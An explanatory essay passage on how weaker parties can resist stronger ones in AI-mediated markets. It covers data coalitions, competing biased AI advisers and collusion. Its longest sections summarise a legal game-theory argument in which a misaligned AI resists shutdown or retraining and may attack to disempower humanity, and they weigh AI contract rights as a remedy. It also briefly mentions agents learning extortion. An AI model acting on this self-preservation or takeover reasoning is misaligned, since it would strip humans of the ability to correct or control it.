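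Real refusals are harder to filter out than symbols. Suppose a group of roasters write "roasted to order" on their offers and turn down any deal that makes them wait more than 30 days for payment. An agent that learns from its records will learn to predict refusals from anyone who uses the phrase. The chain gains nothing by deleting those records, because they are accurate. In the #DeclineNow campaign, DoorDash drivers similarly turned down low-paying orders together so that the company's algorithm would raise their pay.

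But roasters who actually refuse lose sales until the agent learns, and the chain may hold out to see whether the group breaks up. Roasters who agreed on a minimum price could also be breaking competition law.

### Why people stay out of the group

Each roaster would like the others to do the refusing. Hardt and colleagues describe the problem with a simple rule. Let c be the cost of taking part, and let γ be the fraction of the benefit that people get without taking part. A member gets S(α) − c and an outsider gets γS(α), so joining pays only if

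S(α) > c/(1 − γ)

Suppose joining has a cost of 0.1, where full success is worth 1. If outsiders get half the benefit that members get, joining is worthwhile once the group's success reaches 0.2. If outsiders get 80%, that threshold rises to 0.5. At 95% it would be 2, which is impossible, so nobody joins for selfish reasons. When the threshold is achievable, a group that passes it can sustain itself, but until then somebody has to pay people to join.

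The economist Mancur Olson argued that free-riding is worse in large groups. *Let's Influence Algorithms Together* (2024) draws on his work in a study of the millions of music and celebrity fans who coordinate to influence algorithms. Such groups need organisers, incentives and a shared identity, and fans probably have more of these than coffee roasters do.

Having more members doesn't make up for poor discipline either. Karan and colleagues repeated the résumé experiment with some members using the wrong symbol or putting it in the wrong place. In some cases, success fell from nearly 100% to under 60%. A group with 0.25% of the résumés and a 10% error rate did better than one with 0.5% and a 40% error rate. The larger group still had more résumés with the correct signal (0.3% of the total against 0.225%), which suggests that it would have done better without its careless members. *Algorithmic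 Collective Action with Two Collectives* (2025) notes that separate groups can also get in each other's way, because each may be changing its data without knowing about the others.

A coalition therefore suits people who deal with the same learning system, can agree on a simple rule and can keep most of the benefit for members. The phrase "roasted to order" does not meet the last condition, because any roaster can copy it once the agent has learned it.

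### Advice from rivals with different interests

The roaster may not need other roasters if several stronger parties compete for her coffee. A second hotel chain that wanted it would force the first to match its offers. Collina, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, showed that competition can also improve advice, even when every adviser's interests conflict with the user's.

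Their example is a doctor who consults AI models made by drug companies. Each model favours treatments that help the patient, but also its own maker's drug. In the table, which uses invented numbers, each company's score for a treatment is the patient's benefit, plus 4 points if the doctor prescribes that company's drug.

| | Benefit to patient | Value to company A | Value to company B | Average of A and B |
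|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Drug A** | 6 | 10 | 6 | 8 |
| **Drug B** | 8 | 8 | 12 | 10 |

The average is always the patient's benefit plus 2, so the two biases cancel. In general, Collina and colleagues require some weighted average of the providers' interests, plus a constant, to be within ε of the user's interests for every action and every state of the world, even if no single provider's interests are that close.

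Suppose the doctor prescribes drug A because she has not learned from either model that drug B works better. If she learned this from either one, she would switch. Company A would lose 2 points and company B would gain 6, an average gain of 2, which equals the patient's gain. So whenever honest advice would help the patient, at least one company profits by giving it. In a Nash equilibrium between the companies, neither can profit by changing its model, so the doctor must already be getting nearly all the benefit of honest advice. Collina and colleagues proved that, with payoffs on a scale from 0 to 1, she loses at most 2ε compared with a perfectly aligned adviser.

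This proof assumes that honest advice has the same effect whichever company gives it, as it would if the advice showed the doctor the best treatment. It also assumes that she knows how each model behaves and responds in the best way. Collina and colleagues relaxed these assumptions in two other versions. In one, the user reports her beliefs truthfully and sometimes makes mistakes. In the other, she tests all the models and then uses only the best one, and the guarantee holds whatever information each side has.

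In all three versions, the companies fix their models first. The user, as the follower, does all the adapting, yet she ends up close to her own best outcome.

### Shared biases and collusion

The result depends on the providers' biases pointing in different directions. Suppose both companies also make money from surgery and value it at 4 points more than it is worth to the patient. Every weighted average of their valuations is then 4 points too high, and neither company has a reason to say so. Adding a third provider with the same bias wouldn't help.

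Collina and colleagues tested whether a good mix tends to exist. They had a language model judge 1,000 ethical scenarios using a prompt that stood in for a person, then created up to 100 "AI personas" by rewording the prompt. The best mix of personas matched the original much better than any single persona did. This test favours mixes, because the errors caused by random rewording tend to cancel. But mixes also did better when the researchers compared language models' answers to opinion polls with real people's answers. This is better evidence, because real models could easily have shared the same slant. In simulations of the version where the user picks one model, the user always did at least as well as the theory predicted.

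Collusion is another danger, because a Nash equilibrium guarantees only that no company can gain by changing its strategy alone. In the drug example, the companies wouldn't gain by colluding at the patient's expense. Their average payoff rises and falls exactly with the patient's benefit, so they would have less to share.

Companies can benefit from collusion when their interests are weighted unequally. Suppose the user's interests match a mix of 75% of company A's and 25% of company B's. If a secret agreement loses A 1 point and gains B 2, the user loses 0.25. B can then transfer 1.5 points to A, leaving both companies half a point ahead. The companies could also agree to charge more for their models. A mix of the providers' interests doesn't protect the user from higher prices, because no provider shares the user's interest in low ones.

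### A game between humans and AI

Competition among stronger parties does not help a weaker one if they can take what they want. In the law article *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) considered AI systems that have goals that conflict with people's, plan strategically, and are strong enough that either they or humanity could win a fight.

Under current law, such a system is its developer's property. The developer has a strong reason to shut it down or retrain it if its goals are slightly wrong, because a replacement would be more useful. The AI has a reason to resist, since it can't achieve its goals once it is gone. Salib and Goldstein call shutdown, retraining and total control a human "attack", and anything that permanently disempowers people an AI attack. The middle column of the table gives the payoffs in their game, with the AI's first. The last column is an invented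 extension in which peace also brings each side future trade worth 2,500.

| What happens | Under current law | With trade |
|---|---|---|
| Neither attacks | 3,000, 3,000 | 5,500, 5,500 |
| Only the AI attacks | 5,000, 0 | 5,000, 0 |
| Only the humans attack | 0, 5,000 | 0, 5,000 |
| Both attack | 1,000, 1,000 | 1,000, 1,000 |

Under current law, the two sides face a prisoner's dilemma. Each gets 5,000 instead of 3,000 by attacking if the other is peaceful, and 1,000 instead of 0 if the other attacks. Both therefore attack, although both would prefer that neither did. Threatening the AI with punishment doesn't help, because it already expects to lose everything.

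Salib and Goldstein then asked whether a right not to be deleted would be enough. Humans could still make the AI work for them, with payoffs of 1,500 for the AI and 3,500 for humans. The AI would obey because rebelling would bring it only 1,000. But if people became kinder and left it alone, it would gain by attacking them. A small change in the payoffs would also break the arrangement. If a lone attacker got 3,999 instead of 5,000, humans would have only 3,999 to divide with an obedient AI. The AI would need more than 1,000 to obey, and humans would need more than 3,000 to prefer this to leaving it alone, so 3,999 would not be enough for both. And because every improvement for the AI leaves humans worse off, the AI has reason to expect that they will eventually withdraw the right.

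### Why small contracts might keep the peace

Salib and Goldstein propose that people and AI systems make many small contracts rather than sign a treaty not to attack each other, because if one side broke the treaty, nobody would be left to sue. People might offer an AI some computing power in return for a cure for a cancer, for example, and a court could enforce that deal like any other. The AI would also need property rights, to keep what it earned, and the right to sue anyone who harmed it. Corporations already have these rights. Salib and Goldstein think AI systems probably wouldn't need political rights such as voting.

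Unlike a right not to be deleted, a contract leaves both sides better off, so humans would lose something by cancelling it. An attack would destroy all future trade. If trade is worth 100 a year to each side, and each values next year's payoff at 96% of this year's, all future trade is worth 2,500 to each. Peace then yields a total of 5,500, more than the 5,000 from a surprise attack. If they value next year's payoff at only 94%, future trade is worth 1,667, and attacking again yields more than peace.

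An AI with property would also have something to lose. Salib and Goldstein argue that fines and other penalties could then deter it from fraud, violence or gathering too much power.

Trade doesn't remove the danger even with the favourable numbers, because a side that expects an attack still does better by attacking (1,000) than by waiting (0). Peace has become an equilibrium, but mutual attack remains one too, so peace depends on each side believing that the other will choose it. Salib and Goldstein suggest that law helps by giving millions of people the same expectations about what everyone else will do.

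### Who enforces the contract

The roaster can hold the hotel chain to a contract because a court can order the chain to pay, and the chain is much weaker than the state behind the court. A contract between humanity and a very strong AI has no such third party, because human courts would enforce it, and they would have power over the AI only as long as humans did.

Salib and Goldstein largely accept this limit. They restrict their argument to AI systems of "moderate" power, a wide range around human ability, because humans can switch off weaker systems, while much stronger ones may need nothing from people and risk nothing by attacking them. Salib and Goldstein expect the moderate range to last a long time, partly because comparative advantage could keep human work valuable. The argument from comparative advantage has the gaps described earlier.

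A more serious problem is that both sides can foresee the end of this period. Suppose humans expect that in ten years the AI will be strong enough to attack safely. They can count on only ten years of trade, worth about 840 to them at the same 96% rate. Peace would bring them at most 3,840, less than the 5,000 from attacking now. The AI can work this out too, which gives it a reason to attack first. So the contracts may fail long before the courts lose their power.

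If many AI systems depended on the same courts for their dealings with each other, they would have a reason to protect those courts even after people could no longer do so. But Salib and Goldstein treat AI as a single player and think it plausible that the first system of this kind will be the only one that matters.

Contract and property rights could also make an AI stronger by letting it buy computing power and other resources. Salib and Goldstein think this is less likely to increase the danger than it seems, because the same rights give the AI more to gain from peace. Whether they are right depends on whether the value of trading with people grows faster than the AI's chance of winning a fight. The payoffs in their game don't settle this, because they chose the numbers to illustrate the game's structure.

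### A decent agent for everyone

Parties under the same courts could still be unequal if one has a worse AI agent. A government or a marketplace could address this by guaranteeing everyone a good agent. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* argues that agents could give ordinary people help that mainly wealthy people now get from lawyers, brokers and personal assistants. Agents might also make coalitions easier to organise by finding people with the same complaint and arranging for them to leave a service together.

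In Liang and Xu's negotiations against an opponent using GPT-5.2, upgrading from GPT-5-mini to GPT-5.2 raised a seller's share of the surplus by 14 percentage points but a buyer's by only 3. So a guaranteed agent might help the roaster a lot when she sells coffee and only slightly when she buys equipment. It would also have to keep up with the chain's agent, because the chain could always pay for something better than the guaranteed minimum.

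If every small business used the same standard agent, the chain could practise against a copy of it thousands of times. In Weis and colleagues' experiment, a new agent trained against a frozen one learned to extort it. The supplier could make this harder by updating the standard agent often. It could also build the agent around a learning rule without swap regret, which would at least limit what a planner could gain.

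An agent is also useless if the other side can refuse to deal with it. Amazon, WhatsApp and *The New York Times* already restrict automated access in their terms of service. In a lawsuit between Amazon and the AI company Perplexity, a US court has been moving towards a standard under which an agent needs permission from the platform as well as from its user. This standard would let the stronger party block the weaker party's agent.

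*The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* proposes that people who may use a service should normally be able to use it through an agent. Agents would have to say whom they act for, and platforms would have to disclose how they treat agents and restrict them only as far as necessary to prevent a concrete harm. These rules would give the roaster's agent access but wouldn't make it a better negotiator.

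### Matching agents by strength

A marketplace could instead allow negotiations only between agents of similar strength. The hotel chain would then have to use a weaker model when it dealt with the roaster.

In Liang and Xu's results, matching weak agents with each other would have raised the GPT-5-mini seller's share by 10 points, less than the upgrade did. It would have raised the GPT-5-mini buyer's share by 7 points, more than an upgrade did. But matching weak agents can hurt their owners, since the baseline models in that study often agreed to contracts that lost money for one side. Two strong agents might also find a delivery schedule that two weak ones would miss.

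The marketplace would also need a measure of strength. A ranking by general capability would miss differences between developers' models and differences in patience, both of which affected the split in Liang and Xu's negotiations. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Australian government, describes agents' abilities as "jagged", meaning that an agent can be excellent at one task and poor at another. An agent that ranks low overall might therefore be very good at bargaining.

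Somebody would also have to check which model each side was using. Reid and colleagues distinguish between systems that one organisation controls, shared environments where several organisations accept common rules, and open environments with no central authority. A marketplace with common rules could run every agent on its own computers and keep them equally capable. On the open internet, the chain could present a strong agent as a weak one, and the roaster could not check.
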